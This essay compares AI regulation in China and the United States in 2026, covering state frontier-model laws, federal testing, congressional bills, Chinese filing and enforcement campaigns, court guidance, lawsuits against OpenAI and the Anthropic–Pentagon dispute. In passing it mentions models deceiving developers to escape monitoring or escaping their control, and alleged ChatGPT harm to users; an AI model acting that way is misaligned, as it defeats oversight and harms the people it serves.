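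SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who in the company is responsible. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, whereas China's filing rules exempt in-house tools.

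California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents drops to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state also bars companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers. RAISE has no such whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, mainly producing a basic report on each new model and reporting incidents.

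Illinois approved the third law, SB 315, in 2026. It too requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks and publish a safety framework. It is the only one of the three that requires outside evaluation of models, because legislators removed that requirement from SB 53 and RAISE before they became law. Illinois thus requires roughly what six companies later promised the White House. CSIS puts the harm thresholds in all the current state bills at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

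All three concern a narrow set of disasters, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 also covers models that escape their developer's control. A model that put a million people out of work or spread political falsehoods would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The fines are also small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has the full duties, and a much smaller share for companies such as Google.

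### What the compute threshold leaves out

Legislators like to base thresholds on training compute because a company can calculate it before training starts, but it is a rough measure of danger. De Mooy notes that algorithms become more efficient, and that additional training that uses little compute can make a model much more capable without bringing it near the threshold.

DeepSeek's V3, which unsettled American investors in early 2025, is a good example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

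- Training compute: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Share of the threshold: (3.3 × 10²⁴) / 10²⁶ ≈ 3%

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with too little computing power for SB 53 to cover it, even if the law had been in force and DeepSeek had been a Californian company with billions in revenue. China's filing requirement for public chatbots applies regardless of the size of the training run. The American approach spares small developers the paperwork, but it relies on the most dangerous models also being the ones that take the most computing power to train.

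### One release under both systems

Suppose the company that completed the Chinese filing process for its chatbot launches the same product in California. It trained the underlying model with more than 10²⁶ operations, keeps the model closed, and earns over $500 million a year.

Before launching a model, the company must have its safety framework on its website. It tests the model for catastrophic risks in the way the framework describes and decides for itself whether the results are acceptable. On or before launch day, it publishes a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. No state official has to read the report before the launch. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks its own framework, but a framework with few commitments is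 easier to follow.

The federal process is optional and starts earlier. The company asks whether its model is covered, and the NSA director decides. If the model is covered, the company can hand it over to the government for up to 30 days, then give trusted partners access, and then launch it. The company may also send the model to CAISI under a separate agreement. The June order does not require the company to wait for a verdict before launching.

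OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 went less smoothly than that outline suggests. On 26 June 2026 the company announced that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The episode took twelve days, whereas Sheehan says some Chinese companies waited several months for approval under the 2023 rules. Those companies, however, were complying with a published regulation rather than a request.

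The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models, so OpenAI knew how a dispute with the government could end. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but the timing supports its argument. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate, and one release isn't enough to show what would happen to a company that refused. The administration has at least shown that it can take a model off the market without a licensing law.

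| | China | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Public services that can shape opinion, whatever their size | Developers of very large models, with the fullest duties for the richest | Nobody |
| Before launch | The regulator must accept the filing | The developer publishes its report | The developer may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Political content | At least 90% of answers to test questions must be acceptable | No test | No test for public release |
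| Catastrophic risks | Mostly non-binding advice | The developer must assess them and publish summaries | Government tests, with few published results |
| What the public can read | Names of accepted services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Little beyond the executive order |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the June order; export controls can restrict access |

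American and Chinese rules differ most on political content. Developers in China must test their chatbots' political answers before launch, while a developer in California can ignore what its chatbot says about the governor. The difference is smaller for companies that sell to the US government, because a 2025 order against "woke AI" sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. The Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand content changes in return for clearing a release. It gives no example, but a secret framework would make one hard to discover.

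American rules require more than Chinese rules on catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon and to publish a summary. China's filing process requires neither. A small company that builds an app on another company's model has to register the app in China, but it has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE, which apply only to companies that develop models.

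Trump's remark about the cancelled signing suggests that the United States chose lighter rules to stay ahead of China. But one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out that both countries are regulating AI much as they earlier regulated the internet. If so, habit may explain the difference between their rules equally well. Heavy regulation also need not stop an industry from catching up. Sheehan observes that China largely caught up while it had the world's most burdensome AI rules, though he doesn't think the rules caused this and attributes more to talent, capital and computing power. It is unclear how much faster Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, and Sheehan notes that some of them gave up on generative AI because of the requirements.

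### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
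|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
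| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would be the closest to China's filing system, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. However, a statute would give the government clear authority, which the present arrangement lacks.

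The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. SB 53, by contrast, sends its fines to the state and gives accident victims nothing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

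Who does the testing matters as much as the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), writing about an earlier blueprint, warned that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new releases. It also suggested that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Both points favour the SAFE AI Act's design, if Congress pays for the staff.

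None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, although his own March recommendations had called for a light version. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but the president can veto its bills.

### The dispute over pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption want one federal rulebook in place of up to fifty. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, and a company that serves the whole country has to track all of them. Small developers are less able to afford the lawyers needed to do this. States also lack the classified information that federal testers use, and a large state can end up setting policy for people in other states, who didn't elect its legislature.

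Opponents answer that the state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier model safety. They argue that if Congress replaced them with weak rules, the public would have to rely on company promises and a federal framework it cannot read. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax's report on a draft federal bill.

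That bill was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026. It proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft could displace all three frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written, because its pre-emption was so broad.

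The draft was weaker in some ways than the state laws it would have displaced, but stricter in at least one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the states', did not require anyone to have been harmed. But the definition left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

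Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban in July, when they introduced the original FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, said the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but would generally let states regulate how people use AI. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

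The cost argument is weak for the frontier laws. New York copied California's thresholds and much of its wording, so a developer can write one framework for both states, report every incident within the shorter of the two deadlines and hire one auditor to satisfy Illinois. The full duties in California and New York also apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for the many state bills on chatbots and automated decisions, which affect far more businesses. It would also become stronger for frontier models if states imposed conflicting technical requirements.

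The opponents' argument also has limits. The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A federal law with that power might protect people better even if it replaced all three. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as the December bills do, though companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. SB 53 could reduce some of this duplication because it already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies California's as well.

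## Enforcement records in the two countries

Chinese regulators publish running totals of the AI services they accept and the accounts they close, but they seldom name a company they have punished. American authorities mostly enforce the rules through lawsuits, which name the company and set out the allegations. Both kinds of record show what the authorities are willing to pursue in public, but comparing closed accounts with court cases can't establish which country is stricter.

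### Filings and registrations in China

By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services, and its local offices had registered 955 applications that run on a filed model, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by two thirds in those ten months, and registrations more than doubled. The figures for the months in between come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and their companion reports. The March–April totals are sums of the other figures.

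| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 | Digital Policy Alert |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
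| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Registration, the lighter procedure, is growing faster than filing. In September and October 2025 the authorities added 73 filings and 35 registrations, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Registrations made up about a third of that total, and 63% in the same two months of 2026. More developers are probably building on other companies' accepted models, which is good business for the owners of those models. Some of the rise may also come from apps that were already running and registered late, because the CAC began a campaign against unregistered services in April.

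Foreign brands can also complete the filing process. In July, the CAC announced filings for seven phone-based services, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

Filing also seems to have become quicker, at least in Beijing. Some of the first applicants waited several months. In February 2026 Beijing officials put the city's average at two months and credited one-to-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed 216 filings by then, more than anywhere else in China and about 27% of the national total. But such averages normally cover only finished applications, so a company that gave up after a year would not raise the two-month figure. Refusals are even harder to count, because the CAC does not say how many companies applied.

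### The 2026 campaign

The CAC regularly runs "Clear and Bright" campaigns, in which local offices and internet platforms concentrate on one kind of online problem for a few months. The campaign that began in April 2026 targeted AI applications. Its first phase dealt largely with the services themselves, including models that had not been filed, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC announced in July that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and that over 6 million pieces of information and nine open-source datasets had been removed.

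The second phase dealt with what people make with AI. It removed another 5.61 million pieces of information and led to action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Some newspapers reported 5.61 million as the campaign's total, but that can't be right if the first phase alone exceeded 6 million.

These totals measure activity better than punishment. Platforms deleted much of the content at the CAC's urging, and one deleted video counts as much as one deleted comment. The September notice mentions warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for apps whose operators refuse to make corrections, but not how many apps received each penalty or how large the fines were. It also replaces most characters of the offenders' names with asterisks, which makes the cases hard to check.

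The notice credits large companies with checking training data strictly and limiting harmful output, naming ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that officials pressed the same companies to examine their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. Both accounts may be accurate, but only the second suggests that the regulator had found something wrong.

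App store reviews may affect small developers more than fines do. Huawei began checking filing and labels in its app store reviews during the first phase. A developer who skips filing can therefore lose access to customers even if the CAC never opens a case.

### What the CAC punishes

The published actions fall unevenly across the subjects that the rules cover.

| Target | Published actions | Source |
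|---|---|---|
| Political content | No example in the September notice that officials described as political | Xinhua |
| Fraud and fakes | Over 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, often to sell goods; later, fake disaster scenes and face-swapped celebrities | Bird & Bird; Xinhua |
| Minors | Accounts with AI videos of pregnant or abused children; chatbot characters with sexual content | Xinhua |
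| Privacy | No example in the September notice; the courts have dealt with unlawful collection of minors' data | Xinhua; Bird & Bird |
| Labelling | Apps that left out visible or hidden labels | Bird & Bird |
| Severe model risk | No case in the July results; the nearest is work against data poisoning | Merits & Tree |

The CAC seems, from its examples, to spend most of its public effort on fakes, vulgar content and harm to children. Most governments would object to much of this. A few examples have more to do with taste or ideology, such as accounts that used AI to give *Journey to the West* and other classic novels sensational plots.

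The lack of openly political cases is weak evidence that officials tolerate political content. Developers have to test for such content before launch, so a service that passes should produce fewer violations afterwards. The CAC also gave no breakdown of the roughly 11 million items removed, and a category such as "false information" could include political posts. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of Chinese AI systems. If so, most political control would happen inside companies and would not appear in enforcement records.

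The gap on severe model risk is easier to explain because the guidance on it is mostly voluntary. In the July results, the CAC praised MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. But the safeguard was the company's own, and the CAC did not say whether it had tested how well the safeguard worked.

Some of the clearest sanctions concern the labelling of AI content. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned the operators of several apps, ordered corrections and had apps taken down. Some apps had omitted visible labels from AI content or hidden labels from the file data, and some platforms had failed to check uploads for hidden labels. Bird & Bird's account of the notice doesn't include company names. The CAC has reportedly also sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, ByteDance's tools for editing and generating video, over labelling.

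A related drive in 2026 covered staged short videos, whether or not their makers used AI. In about two months, platforms removed 241,000 videos and added or corrected labels some 1.3 million times, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). Some offenders posed as delivery riders, including a "single father" who took his child along on deliveries. The CAC closed or silenced the accounts for misleading the public with invented hardship. If the scenes were staged, viewers had a right to know. But the same power could be used against real riders who complain about their work, and an outsider would have trouble telling real complaints from staged ones.

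### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Someone whom an AI system has defamed or impersonated needs a court more than an enforcement campaign. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on how judges should handle AI disputes. According to the court's summary, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the articles apply existing statutes, including the Civil Code. They are guidance and carry less legal weight than a formal judicial interpretation.

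Unless a statute sets a stricter standard, a person harmed through AI must show that somebody was at fault. According to People's Daily's report on the guidance (2026), the court wanted to avoid burdening a young industry so heavily that it would stop innovating.

If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, that person can notify the provider, which must then promptly take steps such as stopping the chatbot from repeating the claim. The provider is liable for the damage if it fails to do so, but it is not automatically liable for the first false answer. If a user deliberately tricked the chatbot into making the false claim, the user is liable, and the provider can share that liability if it ignored a notice.

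CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) quotes Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explaining that a provider can't foresee everything users will type and can't be expected to review every answer in advance. Earlier rulings had differed on whether providers were liable. The provider was not liable in the country's first case over an AI "hallucination" (a confident falsehood), but a provider was found liable in another case, over invented crimes, as People's Court Daily recounts in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

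The court's standard is lighter than the CAC's. The CAC expects a company to test thousands of answers and screen what users type before any harm occurs, while the court expects it to act once a victim complains. The two standards can coexist because a company that escapes a lawsuit still has to satisfy the CAC. But companies owe the duty to prevent harm mostly to the CAC, and a victim who wants compensation will usually have to find the false statement and report it first.

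The guidance also helps victims by letting judges issue quick injunctions under Article 8, for instance against a sexual deepfake. These can apply to the AI provider as well as the person who made the deepfake. If a company holds relevant records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain, according to Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. This could matter a great deal, since an injured person rarely has access to a model's logs.

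Developers also gained. Training on lawfully public personal information will generally not count as an infringement if the use is reasonable and the person has not refused, but the developer needs consent if the use would seriously affect that person. Someone who gives away open-source code and discloses its functions and risks may escape liability altogether, as People's Court Daily explains in *以人为本智能向善* (2026).

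The court did not settle the most valuable copyright question, which is whether companies may train models on other people's works without permission. A judge told China Youth Daily (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, that opinions had differed too much during the drafting. Authors and AI companies will have to keep litigating the question case by case. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reports that the courts have many AI cases, including some brought by workers whose employers tried to replace them with AI.

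### Lawsuits and challenges in the United States

States have brought the biggest public cases against an American AI developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

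These are allegations, and a court may reject them, but they show what the new frontier laws leave out. The alleged victims are individual users, and their injuries fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. China's companion measures address some of the same dangers by requiring providers to intervene when a user is at risk. The American states are instead asking courts to decide afterwards whether a company did enough. Litigation is slower, but it could force OpenAI to disclose internal documents that no Chinese notice would contain.

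Enforcement of SB 53 is harder to track. The law exempts incident reports from California's public-records rules, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but a year without one could mean that companies followed their safety frameworks closely or that they wrote frameworks that are hard to violate.

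The federal government has backed xAI in court against Colorado, whose law covers ordinary decisions about people, not frontier safety. The case therefore won't settle whether California can make developers publish safety frameworks, though a broad ruling could encourage more challenges.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft policy on AI companies that advertise accuracy or objectivity. Under the draft, as Merits & Tree summarises it, a company may be deceiving its customers if it claims objectivity but steers the model's answers for undisclosed reasons. The draft creates no new offence and would not stop a company from selling an openly partisan chatbot. If applied evenly, the policy would protect users from hidden bias. But companies would know that an administration that dislikes "woke AI" could choose which hidden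 biases to investigate.

### When a federal test finds a problem

Neither the testing agreements nor the June 2026 order requires a developer to act on the test results. The developer can fix the model, delay it, restrict it to selected customers or release it anyway.

American officials can still ask for a limited release, as they did with GPT-5.6, or use export controls, as they did with Fable 5. Neither episode provides a clear rule, so the next developer can't look up which findings would lead to a request, how long a restriction would last or what evidence officials would need to lift it.

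The uncertainty that encourages companies to cooperate could also make them reluctant to hand over a model, since the tests could give officials a reason to restrict it. Developers of open models face less of this pressure. In August the White House said that Chinese open-weight models did not have to go through American safety testing, according to the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

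### Enforcement that leaves no trace

Much enforcement never becomes a case. During the 2026 campaign, officials in Zhejiang gave major platforms individual compliance advice, and officials in Guangdong pressed several apps individually to correct violations. The September notice gives each effort one sentence and does not name the companies. In the United States, a phone call from the White House can have a similar effect, and the public may hear of it only if the company complains.

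Officials also choose which cases to announce. A regulator that wants to reassure parents will publicise action on child safety, while one that wants to avoid embarrassing a company the government favours may deal with that company's problems privately. Most US state attorneys general are elected, so they too have reasons to prefer popular cases against famous defendants. More announcements about children could therefore mean more harm to children, greater effort by regulators or better publicity.

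When a rule deters everyone from breaking it, regulators have no violations to punish. If every Chinese developer trains its model to avoid discussing a leader, the CAC will have no chatbot to penalise for insulting him. A small American company may also drop a risky product after reading about the OpenAI lawsuits. Neither effect appears in case counts. Researchers can detect the first by testing the models, but it is almost impossible to observe products that companies never launched.

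### Did regulation hold China back?

Sheehan argues that China largely caught up despite its heavier rules. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. Within two years, Chinese companies had models that were competitive with American ones in ability and more efficient. The main problem for Sheehan's argument is the companies that never launched.

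Sheehan does not credit the rules for this. He points out that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and that companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and resources to build at scale. He also acknowledges early drawbacks, including the delays and the companies that moved from generative AI to industrial applications.

The timing supports his view that the rules were not decisive. He says American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have much more capital and computing power, citing Anthropic's Mythos. China's filing rules were in force both while the gap narrowed and while it widened again, so they can't by themselves explain the change. Chinese developers are still competing. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the leading closed models in evaluations,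 according to Merits & Tree.

Industry figures are consistent with this. According to an official estimate in the bulletin on Chinese industry, the AI sector grew by 40% in 2025, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. The part that makes models and software frameworks grew by 189%, but from a small base, and it still made up only 7% of the sector, or about 84 billion yuan. Figures for a single country cannot rule out that it would have grown even faster without the rules.

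Chinese models' progress in catching up with American ones is also an imperfect measure of how much China's rules burden companies. The rules exempt research, so a laboratory can train a model and compare it with American rivals before it files anything. The burden falls mainly on launching products, so it would show up more in delayed launches, lost customers and abandoned businesses than in benchmark scores. Nobody has published a full count of these effects.

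The argument therefore works best against the claim that any serious regulation would give China the lead. It is less useful for predicting how much a particular American law would burden developers. Chinese tests mostly cover what a model says, and a developer can often fix a bad answer with more training or a filter. A federal regulator that found a model too capable at hacking might have to delay the company's strongest product. China's experience provides little evidence about this different kind of burden, because the CAC's filing does not test for such dangers.

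Sheehan also credits the way China regulates. Officials wrote narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but years of meetings with developers improved it and, he argues, made enforcement more reasonable. Beijing's two-month average fits that account, but it could also mean that companies have learned what officials object to and remove it before they apply.

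## Government plans, spending and export limits

Both governments also steer AI by funding it, buying it and controlling its export. These choices can be better evidence of their priorities than rules, because money spent on chips can't go to schools, and export bans cost companies sales.

### China's AI Plus plan

*Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a plan from China's State Council, calls for AI in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public governance and global cooperation. Its targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for China to become a "smart society" by 2035.

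The targets do not define what their percentages refer to. If 70% means the share of people with a recent phone that has AI features, ordinary phone sales will account for much of the progress towards it. If it means the share of companies that use agents for real tasks, the target is far harder to meet. The targets also measure adoption rather than benefit, so a clerk whose employer makes her use an agent counts as much as a patient who gets a faster diagnosis.

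The plan also promises to enable "all people to share in the benefits of AI development", but its headline goals include no numerical target for this. The promise may still be sincere, since benefits are harder to count than devices, but officials are likely to work hardest on what their superiors can measure.

Ren Zhongbao of the NDRC, the planning agency, gave more detail on 3 November 2026. Zhou reports that the agency expects the output of "emerging pillar industries", a category wider than AI, to double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. The agency has selected 136 large projects in which companies can try out new technology on real problems. It will also encourage buyers to take the first units of new Chinese products, and will use "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies. Ren asked local governments to choose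 industries that suit them, presumably to stop them all from subsidising the same ones.

### State funds, vouchers and shares

Much of the money for these plans passes through investment funds. The third phase of the national chip fund started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. In March 2025, the NDRC announced a venture capital fund intended to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over time, including money from local governments and private investors.

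Cities subsidise computing more directly. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers to help companies rent computing power. These help small developers that can't afford their own chips, though part of the benefit goes to data centre owners.

The state also holds shares in AI companies, for two different purposes. Funds owned by cities such as Hangzhou and Chengdu have invested in Zhipu, as an ordinary investor might. But in 2021 a fund that the CAC had helped set up took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. A 1% stake brings in little money, so the state must value it mainly for the seat. The subsidiary held licences for some of ByteDance's main Chinese apps, which suggests that the state wanted influence over content.

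### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It presents AI as a race that the United States must win, and argues that winning will bring Americans prosperity and security. It also proposes retraining workers and studying how AI affects jobs, but sets no national target for adoption.

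CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan. The plan recommends investing in ways to understand and control AI models, but CSIS found few details on how the administration would do so. The clearest instructions concern obstacles to the industry. Under the plan, for example, the federal communications regulator would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

Federal support for data centres consists mostly of permits, land and tax relief. An order that Trump signed with the plan speeds up permits for large data centres and opens federal land to them. That summer, Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. These measures cost the Treasury money but don't appear as AI spending in any budget, so American support looks smaller than it is.

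Chip companies also receive direct support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned some of this money into shares, taking 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel:

- Shares bought: 433.3 million at $20.47 each ≈ $8.9 billion
- Source: $5.7 billion in grants not yet paid, plus $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for defence

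The US government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its stake in Intel is about ten times as large as the one the Chinese fund took in ByteDance's subsidiary, but the government has less formal say. It can still apply pressure in other ways. Intel depends on federal subsidies and defence orders, and two weeks before the deal Trump had called for its chief executive to resign.

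### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Defence purchasing gives the government a different kind of influence, as Anthropic found in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value.

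Anthropic's terms for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were pressing four AI companies to agree to this. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

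On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

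The department argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The questions reportedly concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander has reason to worry about depending on a tool whose maker may object to the mission.

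Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was written before AI could do so much with people's data. A lawful use could therefore still be dangerous. The company also said it could not see the department's prompts or change a model once the department was running it, so its restrictions were only terms in a contract. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

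Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed it that they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin accepted that the department was free to buy from someone else.

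On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter because the law defines risk by what a company does. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. It concluded that the department "reasonably feared" such changes (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also thought that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between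 accepting the department's terms and being branded a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

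For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The California judgment gives civilian agencies more freedom to use Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

The dispute is good evidence of what the department values, because Hegseth preferred to lose Claude, which he had credited with "exquisite capabilities", rather than accept two limits on its use. It fits less well with the suspicion that American policy simply serves shareholders, since Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen. Both sides claimed to be defending the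 public. Congress could settle part of the argument by deciding how far the military may use AI to watch Americans.

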